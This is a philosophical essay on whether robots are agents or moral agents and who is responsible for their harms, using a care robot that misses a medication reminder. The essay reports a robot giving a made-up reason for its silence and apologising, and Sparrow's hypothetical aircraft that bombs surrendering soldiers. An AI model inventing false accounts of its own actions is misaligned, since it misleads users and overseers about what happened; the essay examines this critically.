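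Jackson and Williams deliberately leave intentions, motives and knowledge out of their definition of agency. On their account, a robot can insult the woman without intending to, or without having any intentions at all. A doll can't insult her, even if a child imagines that it does, because it doesn't respond to what people do. The definition captures a real difference between dolls and robots. But they designed it to fit the way roboticists already talk, so it isn't evidence that roboticists are right to attribute agency to robots.

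### Nyholm's four forms of agency

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) also thinks it is better to look first at the functions robots can perform, though he does not object in principle to theories that focus on intentions. He distinguishes four increasingly demanding forms of agency, each of which can be limited to a particular domain, such as driving.

The simplest kind of agency is basic agency, which means pursuing a goal based on representations of one's surroundings. Nyholm borrows an example from Philip Pettit, who imagines a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. When it finds one, it does something with it, such as putting it in a bucket. Otherwise it keeps moving. Principled agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue its goal. For example, a footballer trying to score may not carry the ball into the net. In supervised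 and deferential agency, an authority such as a referee also watches over the agent and can stop it or take control.

Responsible agency is the most demanding kind. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its actions and can defend or change them on the basis of principles. Nyholm stresses that such an agent may keep its position when criticized. A player has to accept the referee's decision. But two players who argue after the match about whether a tackle was fair owe each other reasons, and either could be right.

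Nyholm attributes every form of agency except responsible agency to an automated car. The car uses sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to drive to its destination, and it follows the traffic rules. Someone also supervises it, either a person inside who can take over or engineers who monitor and update it. But it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it does.

A small child is a similar kind of agent. She can cross the room to fetch her toys and follow her parents' rules, and she answers to her parents, but she probably can't yet argue about the merits of what she is doing. However, she can do many more kinds of thing than the car, and she can act on her own initiative. She pursues her own goal when she plays with her toys while her parents watch, but theirs when they tell her to rake leaves and check how she does it. Nyholm thinks the car is always in the position of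 the child with the rake, since people decide where it should go and how it should drive. He calls this collaborative agency, and it leads him to place responsibility on the humans involved.

How much agency the care robot has depends partly on its design. If it only plays a recording at eight o'clock, like an alarm clock, it hardly has even basic agency, because nothing in the room affects what it does. If it checks whether the woman has opened the pill box and tries again when she has not, it has as much basic agency as Pettit's robot.

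The robot has principled agency if rules constrain how it pursues this goal. For example, it might never suggest a double dose after a missed one, and never speak while the bedroom lights are off. If programmers write these rules into ordinary code, the robot cannot get around them. A language model given the rules as instructions will usually follow them, but not always. A robot that sometimes breaks its rules can still have principled agency, just as footballers who sometimes handle the ball are still playing a game with rules.

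Supervision is more doubtful in a private home than on the road. The woman can switch the robot off, her daughter may be able to change its schedule, and the manufacturer can update its software. But while a person in an automated car can see where it is going, nobody was watching for the reminder on the evening it failed. The woman noticed only the next morning, and the robot's explanation may have kept her from telling anyone. If nobody looks at its records, the robot is deferential, because it would obey an order to stop, but barely supervised.

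### Agents that are strong in one respect and weak in another

Dung prefers to describe agents on five dimensions rather than on a single scale like the four forms of agency, because one system can surpass another in some respects and fall behind it in others. The most basic is goal-directedness, since something without goals is not an agent. Autonomy is the ability to start activity without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. The other two are planning and acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality.

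Dung considers language models low on two of these dimensions, autonomy and efficacy, at least without additions, because they wait for a prompt and produce only text. Putting one in a robot changes this, since timers and cameras can prompt the model when nobody has spoken, and a robot with an arm could bring the woman her pills. A robot might also remind her to eat at seven so that the pills do not upset her stomach at eight. On Dung's account, this counts as planning only if the robot has learned that the meal serves the later goal, and not if it is following an order of reminders that a programmer planned.

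Acting for reasons is the hardest dimension to assess. Dung discusses an argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin about reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards. Some of these systems choose actions by representing what would follow from each one and how valuable that outcome would be. Butlin concludes that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, and therefore act for reasons. Dung thinks this shows only a sophisticated kind of goal-directedness. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. This definition does not require consciousness, but Dung leaves open whether a being without consciousness could meet it.

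Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, reject the search for a threshold that divides agents from everything else. They argue that some artificial systems are social agents of an unfamiliar kind because they respond to social norms and intervene in human relationships. Someone who simply denies that a care robot is an agent may overlook how it affects a family. For instance, a daughter may phone less often because the robot keeps her mother company. Symons and Abumusab also distrust the use of common sense to judge agency, since companies have commercial reasons to build products that fool it.

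Degrees and dimensions of agency are useful for describing and comparing machines, but less useful when a person has to make a decision. The woman can either accept the robot's apology or treat it as a symptom of a fault and ring the manufacturer, and she can't work out which to do from a score on five dimensions.

### Can a robot answer for what it did?

In 2017 it was easy to say that a car couldn't discuss its driving, but a robot with a language model can discuss almost anything, including its own failures. The care robot gave a reason for its silence and apologised, as a responsible human carer might have done. It would already have responsible agency if that required only the right words.

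Nyholm's definition requires more, because defending an action means giving the reason for which the agent acted. If the reminder failed because of a lost connection, the robot had no reason for staying silent and was defending a decision it never made. People also invent explanations of their behaviour, often sincerely, but they usually know whether they chose to keep quiet or were unable to speak. Engineers could improve the robot by basing its speech on a record of what the rest of the machine did, so that it would report that it had been offline.

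A responsible agent can also change what it does in response to criticism. Suppose the woman tells the robot to wake her next time, and it promises to. If engineers have connected its language model to the reminder schedule, it will wake her. Otherwise, it will fail again in the same circumstances and apologise just as well.

But waking her might show only that the robot obeys, which requires no more than supervised and deferential agency. A better test would include bad criticism. Suppose her son complains that the reminders interrupt the football and tells the robot to skip them. If the robot gives way to him as readily as to her, it is deferring to whoever spoke last, and if it refuses because its code forbids any change, it is following a rule. A responsible agent would recognise that her complaint is good and his is not, and would act on the difference in situations nobody had prepared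 it for.

The philosopher Alison Hills lists abilities that come with understanding why something is so, and Semler uses her list to say what moral understanding requires. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. Language models can often do these things in conversation, which makes conversation a weak test. A system might explain perfectly why a patient must not miss her medicine and still have no control over whether she gets it.

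A robot only imitates responsible agency if its apology has no connection with what it did or will do. If the apology does have that connection, the robot could begin to satisfy Nyholm's definition, provided that understanding criticism means responding to it correctly across a wide range of cases. Some philosophers think understanding is something else, which correct responses cannot provide, however many there are.

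### Véliz on moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz describes a moral zombie that gives to charity and betrays people just as humans do, but never feels pain, guilt or sympathy. She can easily imagine such a creature, but she thinks it is incoherent to consider it a moral agent. She thinks algorithms and robots are similar enough to moral zombies that they aren't moral agents either.

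Philosophers commonly associate moral agency with governing oneself, which involves responding to reasons, and with being accountable to others. Véliz thinks both depend on caring about something. If a robot sees a man struggling with his shopping and offers to carry it, she would say that his struggle triggers an instruction but gives the robot no reason to help, because the robot has no desire to relieve him and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, if a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but it is doubtful that it moves for the reason she gave.

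Véliz concludes from this that beings that cannot feel cannot value anything, and that beings that value nothing cannot act for moral reasons. She holds that a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of every kind of suffering. A person who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. On this view, the care robot's "sorry" expresses no remorse, even if the robot never misses another reminder.

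One of Véliz's supporting claims, that people can only program an algorithm and cannot persuade it with good reasons, has become harder to defend. Users now change what language models do by giving them reasons in plain English, and chatbots sometimes refuse requests and cite moral objections. She could reply that such reasons are just more input and that the outcome does not matter to the model. This is a fair reply, but her case would then depend entirely on the connection between caring and feeling.

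A functionalist would say that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz doubts that machines will ever fully act like moral agents, because they follow instructions that only approximate moral reasons. A robot instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and programmers cannot foresee every exception. This objection is stronger against a list of rules than against a language model, which nobody programs exception by exception, although language models also fail in unexpected ways.

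She gives more weight to the practical worry that calling machines moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. This danger is real and a reason to be careful in describing robots, but it isn't evidence about what robots are. Even if a robot were a moral agent, its manufacturer could share the blame, as an employer sometimes does with an employee.

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe examine the traditional dispute over whether moral agency requires consciousness, rationality or free will, and look for a more openly normative approach. Véliz cites them among writers who would stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents. She finds this unsatisfying because people ask the question for a practical purpose. If the machine is not a moral agent, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does.

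### Could an agent that feels nothing understand morality?

Semler answers Véliz by going through the capacities that moral agency seems to require and arguing that an agent could have each of them without consciousness. For example, an agent that felt nothing could still have a concept of pain. It would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Humans often have to rely on such knowledge. They can't imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but they can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

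An agent could also respond to reasons without feeling anything. Suppose the short way home would injure a bystander and a longer way would injure nobody. The agent could count the injury against the short way and choose the longer one without feeling sympathy. Semler thinks it could even want other people to do well, because on a widely held view a desire is a state that helps to produce action, with or without any accompanying feeling.

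Psychopaths can discuss morality but lack guilt and sympathy, and Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Since they are sentient, she also concludes that sentience is necessary but may not be sufficient. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the reason could be their poor rational control over their behaviour. Either way, psychopaths feel some things, so they can't show what an agent without any feelings could do.

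The octopus example has the same limitation, because the people who understand why octopus suffering is bad have suffered themselves. Semler acknowledges the problem, and her claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why a little first-hand pain should make the rest of morality understandable.

Véliz's best explanation is probably that people learn from feeling pain why it matters that pain stops. An agent that has only learned that people avoid pain knows a fact about their preferences, much as it might know that they avoid draughts. Semler would say that the agent can also know that pain is bad and want to prevent it. They ultimately disagree about whether a desire that nobody feels can amount to caring, and neither has a case that would settle it.

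Véliz and Semler disagree less about the robots now in people's homes. Véliz argues that these robots are not moral agents because they are not sentient. Semler argues only that a machine could in principle be a moral agent without consciousness, and she expects genuine artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop. Such a machine might be a moral agent without being a moral patient, although Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy could give a being moral standing even if nothing could be good or bad for it.

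### Robot minds and human minds

People who agree that a robot is a limited kind of agent can still disagree about how to describe what goes on inside it. Nyholm wrote *Other Minds, Other Intelligences* (2019) as a commentary on John Harris, who had extended the problem of other minds to artificial intelligence. The traditional problem is how anyone can know what another person thinks or feels, or whether that person has a mind at all. Harris also discussed how humans might try to read the minds of machines while the machines try to read theirs. Nyholm later described a robot's inner life as "robotic in nature", which suggests that humans will often misread a robot if they assume it works like them.

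Even someone who attributes goals to robots only when this helps to predict them can easily make this mistake. Once the woman has correctly assumed that her care robot aims to get the pills taken, she may also assume that it worries when she does not answer and minds when she ignores it. A human carer with the same aim might well do both, but having the aim does not imply either.

The word "forgot" carries similar assumptions. A person who forgets an appointment may remember it after a hint, and forgetting an important one may suggest that she didn't care enough. A robot that loses its connection at eight o'clock may still have the whole schedule in storage, but a hint won't help it, and its silence is no sign of indifference. If the woman thinks it forgot, she may speak to it more firmly the next evening, when she needs to move the router instead.

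## Is appearance enough to justify treating a robot as a moral agent?

If the woman speaks firmly to her care robot after the missed reminder, she is blaming it without knowing what went on inside it. Coeckelbergh argued in 2009 that this ignorance does not by itself make the blame a mistake, because people also hold one another responsible without being able to see into one another's minds.

### The argument from other minds

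His target is the standard account of moral agency, which reserves responsibility for beings that are conscious, choose freely and know right from wrong. He does not claim that robots meet these conditions. He objects that nobody can check whether anything meets them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can look into another mind, human or artificial, to find out whether it has the mental states that the standard account requires.
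2. People hold one another responsible anyway, and they go by how others appear to them.
3. This practice is good enough to sustain moral life, because people can do it well or badly without seeing into anyone's mind.
4. If appearance justifies people in holding other humans responsible, it also justifies them in holding responsible anything else that appears similar.
5. People are therefore justified in ascribing moral agency and responsibility to robots, to the extent that the robots appear similar to them.

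Coeckelbergh takes his main evidence from everyday life. A man who kept wondering whether his wife was a robot and his colleague a zombie would seem mad to his friends. Most people presume that others are free agents and get on with dealing with them. If they had to settle the facts about each other's minds first, Coeckelbergh writes, their social life would "freeze to death".

He thinks even courts work this way. To decide whether a person accused of murder was responsible, the court reconstructs the crime and tries to imagine the situation of the killer and the victim, without checking the accused's mind for free will. It then reaches a verdict that society more or less accepts.

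It is difficult to argue from what people do to what they are justified in doing. A practice can be common and still be wrong, as when villagers blamed bad harvests on their neighbours' witchcraft. Coeckelbergh recognises that he has to do more than describe what people do, and says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. This would mean that people who go by appearance still have standards to meet.

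He calls such agency and responsibility "virtual" in humans as well as robots, though the word suggests something less than real. A robot has virtual agency if it seems to act on a mental state such as a wish. To have virtual moral agency, it must also seem to choose freely and to be sensitive to right and wrong. The idea also covers characters in computer games, whom players happily blame although nobody believes they have minds.

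### Why Coeckelbergh keeps the human model

Floridi and Sanders had already proposed avoiding questions about minds by counting a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Coeckelbergh thinks they set the threshold for moral agency too low, because they separate being a moral agent from being responsible, whereas people who see a moral agent in ordinary life also hold it responsible. He adds that, like the philosophers who search for minds, they assume an expert can find out what a robot really is, though they describe that reality in terms of systems.

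The philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek wrote of the morality of artefacts because they shape what people do. Coeckelbergh accepts that they do, but points out that nobody holds a speed bump responsible for slowing traffic. He also thinks Verbeek's approach overlooks that people experience a humanoid robot, unlike a speed bump, as more than a thing.

Coeckelbergh therefore keeps the traditional picture of a moral agent, a free and rational being with a conscience and some imagination, and asks which things look like one. His results differ from those of the other two approaches. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes could meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but it has no virtual moral agency because it doesn't look like a moral agent. A robot with a fixed script and a very expressive voice might have some virtual moral agency.

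### Blame and punishment as theatre

Coeckelbergh compares moral life to the theatre. An audience judges the actor playing King Lear by his performance, not by whether he is really going mad. He argues that people also respond to each other's performances offstage, and that robots are starting to take part. Designers choose how robots look, and he expected them to choose human faces, or the faces of animals that remind people of babies. He insists that this does not make moral life a game without consequences. People can also change how they respond to robots, for instance by noticing that they love cute robots and ignore useful ones, and asking whether they should.

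On his view, virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment. A robot probably cannot suffer, so it only needs to appear to suffer. A designer could make a robot that looks unhappy when its owner scolds it, and a few words would often be enough punishment. He notes that people sometimes care more about whether a wrongdoer appears to regret the act than whether the wrongdoer appears to suffer.

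He doubts that anyone should punish robots like this. Punishing them would let people satisfy a grievance without hurting anyone, but that is an advantage only if satisfying such feelings is good. He sees little other benefit, and worries that the practice would make society less humane. A robot could therefore appear responsible for a harm without anyone having a good reason to punish it.

### Does the care robot pass his test?

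In 2009 Coeckelbergh expected some robots to appear to have mental states soon, if they did not already. He did not think that any robot or pet appeared to be a moral agent, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build a robot that did. Until someone built one, he wrote, people should blame users and designers when a robot caused harm, and those humans would have to show that they were not responsible.

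Language models have made the appearance much easier to produce. When the care robot explains that the woman had looked tired, it seems to have noticed a conflict between her sleep and her medicine, imagined how she would feel if it woke her, made a choice, and regretted it. Coeckelbergh found these capacities missing from the robots of his time. Someone who heard only this conversation could reasonably say that the robot passes.

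That judgement might change over time. Suppose the reminder fails on three more evenings, and each time the robot offers an equally touching apology. A human carer who did this would start to seem insincere or ill, but the robot would start to seem like a machine that produces apologies. After several weeks, its conduct no longer matches its apologies, and both affect how it appears.

The result also depends on whose impression counts. Waytz and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues found that people who stop to rate a machine's mind give it low scores, even when it supposedly looks exactly like a person. The care robot would therefore probably fail a test based on what most people would say on reflection, but it would often pass one based on how a person responds in the middle of a conversation. Coeckelbergh appeals to both, since he relies on people's experience of interacting with robots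 and on how robots appear to "most people".

Hasse (2022), commenting on his later writing about robots and language, criticised him for using outdated empirical examples and neglecting what happens when people meet real, material robots. Hasse argues that what people mean by "robot" changes as they engage with such machines. If so, a care robot could pass the test in its first month and fail it in its sixth, even though its software had not changed.

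### Robots that seem to have emotions

Coeckelbergh extended his argument to emotions in 2010. He took seriously the objection that if people need emotions to be moral, robots seem to be excluded because they have no feelings. He drew on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who regards emotions as a kind of judgement about what matters. A father who fears for his child, for example, judges that the child is precious and in danger. A robot that could only follow rules would make no such judgements, and Coeckelbergh compared it to a psychopath. It would also have trouble whenever two of its rules conflicted.

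He proposed that robots might one day learn to create the appearance of emotions and of being fully moral. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality depends on such appearances too. People cannot feel a friend's sympathy and have to judge it from her face and actions.

The comparison with psychopaths also suggests an objection to relying on appearance. Psychopaths can be charming and seem concerned, which makes the dangerous ones more dangerous. Giving a rule-following robot a worried face would not improve its decisions, though it might lead people to trust them more. A nurse's worry is useful because it makes her go back and check on the patient. A robot would need something that makes it do the same, whether or not it feels anything.

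Coeckelbergh could reply that the appearance he has in mind includes the robot going back to check. He doesn't make this argument himself, but it is his best available reply and fits his emphasis on robots that learn. It also raises the standard considerably, since a worried face would no longer be enough.

*The Turing triage test* argues that machines cannot count as persons until they have bodies and faces as expressive as human ones, because the concept of a person is tied to responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy. On this view, a face is more than evidence of a mind, because without a face, people could not respond to the machine as they do to a person. A machine that could only apologise through a loudspeaker would therefore not qualify. This argument makes an expressive appearance necessary for being a person, but doesn't show that appearance is enough.

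### Other minds and known machines

Coeckelbergh's argument is weakest where it treats doubt about robots as the same kind of doubt we have about other people. A man cannot feel his neighbour's toothache, but he has good reason to believe in it, because the neighbour has the same kind of nerves and brain and groans as he would. The care robot has neither nerves nor a brain, and a language model trained on human writing would probably say sorry whether or not it had anything like regret. Certainty is impossible in both cases, but the evidence for the neighbour's pain is much better than the evidence for the robot's regret.

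Coeckelbergh has not answered this objection directly, but two passages on whether robots deserve moral consideration suggest a reply. *Towards a social-relational approach*, from his 2010 work on robot rights, draws on the phenomenological tradition and holds that people can know objects only as they appear to them. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) puts the point in Kant's terms and calls the thing in itself forever inaccessible. If they are right, even an engineer who studies the care robot's code knows only how the robot appears to engineers.

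But even if the engineer's log is only another appearance, it is more useful than the apology because it records that the robot lost its connection at eight o'clock. If "appearance" covers everything anyone can observe, including logs and code, Coeckelbergh's principle is sensible but gives no reason to stop asking how the robot works. If the word covers only what the robot shows its user, following the principle means setting that question aside and ignoring good evidence.

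In 2009 Coeckelbergh leaned towards the narrow meaning of "appearance", suggesting that people could remain agnostic about what goes on inside a robot and concentrate on their interaction with it. A comment he later signed fits the broad meaning better. In it, Dorsch, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2025) criticise the AI welfare movement and base entitlement to care on "empirically identifiable features". They are discussing who should receive care rather than who deserves blame, but identifying such features may well require looking beyond a robot's face and voice.

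### Is virtual blame real?

Coeckelbergh says that virtual responsibility should lead to virtual blame, not real blame. He might mean that people should only pretend to blame robots. The woman who scolds her robot would then be acting out a scene, much as Clark and Fischer believe people do whenever they talk to a robot. That seems harmless, but it hardly needs a philosophical justification, and it doesn't help her find out who should answer for the missed pill. Alternatively, she might resent the robot and feel that it owed her better. This is ordinary blame, and calling it virtual does not make it more appropriate.

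This is harder to resolve because he uses the same word for humans. His argument works only if people also hold one another responsible on the basis of appearance. Yet he writes that if people ascribe virtual responsibility to "a human, a dog or a robot", they should not really blame or punish it. Taken literally, this would mean nobody should really blame a murderer. He accepts part of that conclusion, since he finds the usual justifications for punishment weak and urges great caution in judging people. But he also wants users and designers to face blame, presumably real blame, for the harm their robots do.

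His own explanation is that virtual punishment should be "performant" rather than symbolic, creating the appearance of suffering without making any claim about an inner reality. This describes what happens to the robot, but not what the person blaming it is supposed to think.

He could have given a better reply by starting from what blame is for. When someone blames a colleague for missing a meeting, she usually wants him to explain why and to turn up next time. The woman can sensibly demand both from a robot that can explain its silence and change its schedule, without believing that it deserves to suffer. Virtual blame would then be a real demand made without resentment. If the robot can't do these things, she should make her demand to the manufacturer.

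### When blame is mistaken

Two care robots in neighbouring flats might both stay silent when an evening reminder is due, then apologise the next morning in the same words and the same gentle voice. The first robot had detected that its owner was asleep and postponed the reminder, while the second had lost its connection. The second owner is annoyed that her robot misjudged how tired she was, but it made no such judgement. If only the robots' appearance to their owners matters, both still deserve the same blame.

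Courts try to avoid judging people by appearance alone. A driver who swerves onto the pavement looks reckless, but a court may acquit him if medical evidence shows that he had a seizure. The doctors have found a fact about his body that changes what his behaviour means, without observing his free will. Courts never see into a mind, as Coeckelbergh rightly says, but they do look for evidence that contradicts how a person first appears.

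He replied in 2009 that some perceptions and reconstructions are more adequate than others. He gave little detail about what makes them more adequate, beyond comparing a performance with the ideal of a free, rational and self-conscious agent. The two robots perform equally well by that standard.

In later work, published in 2023, Coeckelbergh explored the idea that people create moral status partly by speaking of it, somewhat as a registrar makes two people married by pronouncing them so. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, a status created this way becomes a social fact, so it doesn't depend on what any individual thinks. A shared language and culture also limit what people can sensibly say. They made this argument in reply to critics who accused them of relativism about moral standing, but they could extend it to responsibility.

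*Is moral status done with words?* argues that such declarations are unlikely to work, because individual declarations will probably conflict with the established conventions of moral talk. If the same is true of blame, the woman cannot make her robot responsible simply by treating it as responsible while everyone around her treats it as an appliance.

If everyone agreed that a robot was a moral agent, the judgement would not be one person's whim, but it could still be a shared mistake. Villagers who blamed witches for failed harvests also agreed with one another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticise the way powerful groups have denied moral standing to others, so they cannot easily treat general agreement as the final test.

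Coeckelbergh's best reply is that blame is mistaken when further appearances would overturn it. The second owner would stop blaming her robot for misjudging her tiredness if she saw the log. This test separates correct from mistaken blame without requiring anyone to see into a mind, and it fits his account of how courts reconstruct a crime. But it makes the first impression provisional. The owner may be justified in speaking sharply to her robot at breakfast, and she should still ask for the log before deciding it was at fault.

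### The company behind the mask

A company can make a care robot look like a moral agent by giving it a sorrowful voice and a lowered head, which is far easier than giving it a conscience. In 2009 Coeckelbergh presented creating this appearance mainly as a challenge for designers, and pointed out that it is a much lower requirement than a real mind. But a robot that looks responsible also gives customers something to blame other than the company. People can fake remorse too, and others usually take an apology less seriously once they learn that a lawyer wrote it. The robot's display of regret was likewise designed by a company with an interest in how its customers respond.

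Coeckelbergh argued in *Artificial companions* that robots can become companions only if people can feel empathy for them, and that this empathy requires robots to mirror human vulnerabilities. He sympathised with the worry that such mirroring is deceptive.

Coeckelbergh gave his fullest answer later, in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics* (2021), where he rejects two opposite ways of thinking about humanlike robots. Supporters of what he calls naïve instrumentalism regard robots as mere tools and anthropomorphism as a bias, which some of them want designers to exploit and others want them to avoid. Supporters of what he calls uncritical posthumanism welcome robots into society as "others" and forget that people made them.

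His alternative is a critical, relational and hermeneutic (interpretive) approach. He argues that a robot has no meaning apart from the people who build it, use it and talk about it. Someone who gives a household robot a woman's name, for example, has already begun to treat it as a companion, and may also be reinforcing the idea that housework is for women. Designers influence such meanings but cannot fully control them, since a user may find a gesture hostile even if its designer meant it to be friendly.

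The approach is critical because it involves asking who benefits. A robot that a company presents as a friend may collect data for sale or steer its user towards certain products. Coeckelbergh warns that the robot's "anthropomorphic mask" can hide human power. He also used the image of a mask in 2009, but then he argued that people could not see the mind behind it and did not need to. By 2021 he wanted them to look behind it for the people who profit from the robot.

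These two pieces of advice are compatible, because journalists and regulators can inspect a company's contracts, design documents and data sales even though nobody can inspect a mind. But the later approach weakens the earlier argument. If people should find out who made a robot appear regretful and why, they cannot decide how they ought to treat it from its appearance alone. Coeckelbergh also criticises naïve instrumentalists for dividing the world into reality and appearance, though his own earlier contrast between real and virtual responsibility relied on that division.

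Coeckelbergh's later approach doesn't settle whether people should build humanlike robots. He argues that roboticists who build them are responsible for trying to foresee what the robots will come to mean to people, and that users share responsibility for the place of robots in society. In a reply to commentators on his work about language and robots, Coeckelbergh (2022) returned to humans' responsibility for interpretation, this time because AI systems were beginning to write texts. He also discussed whether to keep calling robots "quasi-others", a term he described as dangerously indeterminate.

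In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) no longer relies on virtual responsibility when discussing who should answer for harm. He acknowledges that advanced AI may appear to be a responsible agent, but assumes that only humans can be one. He states this openly as an assumption, without arguing for it, and leaves aside whether it is a deep truth or a social convention. He focuses instead on the person affected, to whom those responsible owe reasons. In the case of the missed pill, that person is the woman, and an apology the robot made up does not give her those reasons.

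## Who is responsible for what a robot does?

On Valentine's Day 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google admitted in the accident report that "we clearly bear some responsibility". That May, a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla expressed sympathy but insisted that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm opens his 2017 paper on automated systems with these two crashes. The companies held different people responsible, but neither blamed the car.

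The woman with the care robot is also looking for someone who owes her an explanation. That could be her daughter, the care provider or the manufacturer. Some philosophers fear that as robots do more on their own, there will increasingly be no one who owes people like her an explanation.

### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine that learns causes harm and nobody controls it well enough to be fairly held responsible. Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders, but may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

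The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and the same may be true of an officer who sends out an aircraft that chooses its own targets. Sparrow argues, however, that at some point it becomes unfair to punish a person for a machine's choice. The machine can't be punished either, because punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer and the machine cannot suffer.

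Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make too many decisions of their own for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible for what they do. He believes that somebody must be answerable for every killing in a just war, and concludes that deploying these weapons would be wrong. His conclusion does not cover the weapons of 2007. He thinks a cruise missile that adjusts its own course raises no new problem because it does not really choose anything.

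His argument relies on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, which seems too strong. A hired killer acts autonomously, and the client who paid him is still responsible for the death. Sparrow could answer that the client wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer never wanted anyone to bomb prisoners. But an officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it might bomb prisoners has taken a risk with other people's lives. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* describes a similar reply by Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm can still control the risk of it.

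### Danaher and the retribution gap

When a drunk driver injures a pedestrian, the same person caused the injury, deserves the blame, pays the compensation and goes to prison. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that when a robot causes the injury, no one person fills all these roles. He isn't very worried about compensation, since the law can make a company pay without proof that it was at fault (strict liability), or an insurance fund can pay. He thinks punishment is a harder problem.

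When people suffer harm, they look for someone who deserves to be punished for it. Danaher cites psychological research suggesting that people punish mainly according to what the wrongdoer deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm, but they probably lack the beliefs and intentions that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, a mismatch that Danaher calls a retribution gap.

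He expects this to cause trouble, because people may pick a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that punish nobody. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2020) argues that the wish to punish is itself mistaken, using a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives no reason to trust it. Danaher concedes part of this. If nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person is escaping it, so someone who cares only about whether people get what they deserve has no grounds for complaint. Danaher's argument about the retribution gap is mainly a warning about how people will behave.

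Both gaps depend on crediting the robot with a good deal of independence, so that its own agency comes between the humans and the harm. Danaher says if robots were little more than tools, as remotely piloted drones are, their controllers would be to blame and no gap would open. Unpredictability alone doesn't open a gap. Nyholm imagines someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. The user can't predict what it will do, but is plainly responsible if it hurts someone.

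### Nyholm's bank robbery

Nyholm denies that today's robots act independently enough to do this. He considers their agency collaborative, since people set the robots' goals and supervise them. To find out who is responsible, he therefore looks at how people share responsibility when they act together and one of them is in charge.

Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to give orders if anything goes wrong. Nearly everyone would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks that a robot's human partners are in the adult's position, even when the robot does most of the work. If a passenger is supervising a self-driving car and can take over, as Tesla said its customers should, responsibility falls on the passenger. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating it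 to drive as they think it should, responsibility falls mainly on them.

This is why he objects to Coeckelbergh's 2016 remark that in automated driving "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". The passenger still chose to go to the supermarket, and the company decided how the car would get there. Coeckelbergh was writing about the experience of using such cars, though, and a passenger reading a newspaper may well feel that the remark is true.

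The robbery shows that someone can do most of the work without being responsible. It is less helpful with accidents, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, while nobody wanted the woman to miss her pill. A closer comparison is a family that asks a seven-year-old to remind his grandmother about her medicine every evening. If he forgets, the adults should answer for it, because they gave an important job to an unreliable person and did not check that he had done it.

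Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps are possible. If a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of thin air, perhaps nobody would be responsible for what it did, and the same might be true of robots that humans could no longer control. He also says that people who build a robot companion may have reason to want it to act more independently than a car. A care robot is partly a companion, and its owner may like it better if it starts conversations on its own. This need not create a responsibility gap, because a company that designs a robot to take the initiative has chosen that behaviour and can restrict it.

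### Who should answer for the missed pill?

Nyholm proposes five questions for finding the responsible people. He wrote them for cars and adapted them to military robots, but they can be put to a care robot too:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the robot operating?
2. Who can start it, take over from it or stop it?
3. Whose preferences does its behaviour follow?
4. Who is best placed to observe what it actually does?
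5. Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter as well, because not every responsibility depends on direct control.

The second question doesn't fit this case well. Being able to stop a car matters because a car does harm by moving, but the care robot did harm by staying silent, so switching it off would not have helped the woman. She needed someone to notice the silence and remind her. Nobody had that job that evening, and whoever decided it was unnecessary should explain why.

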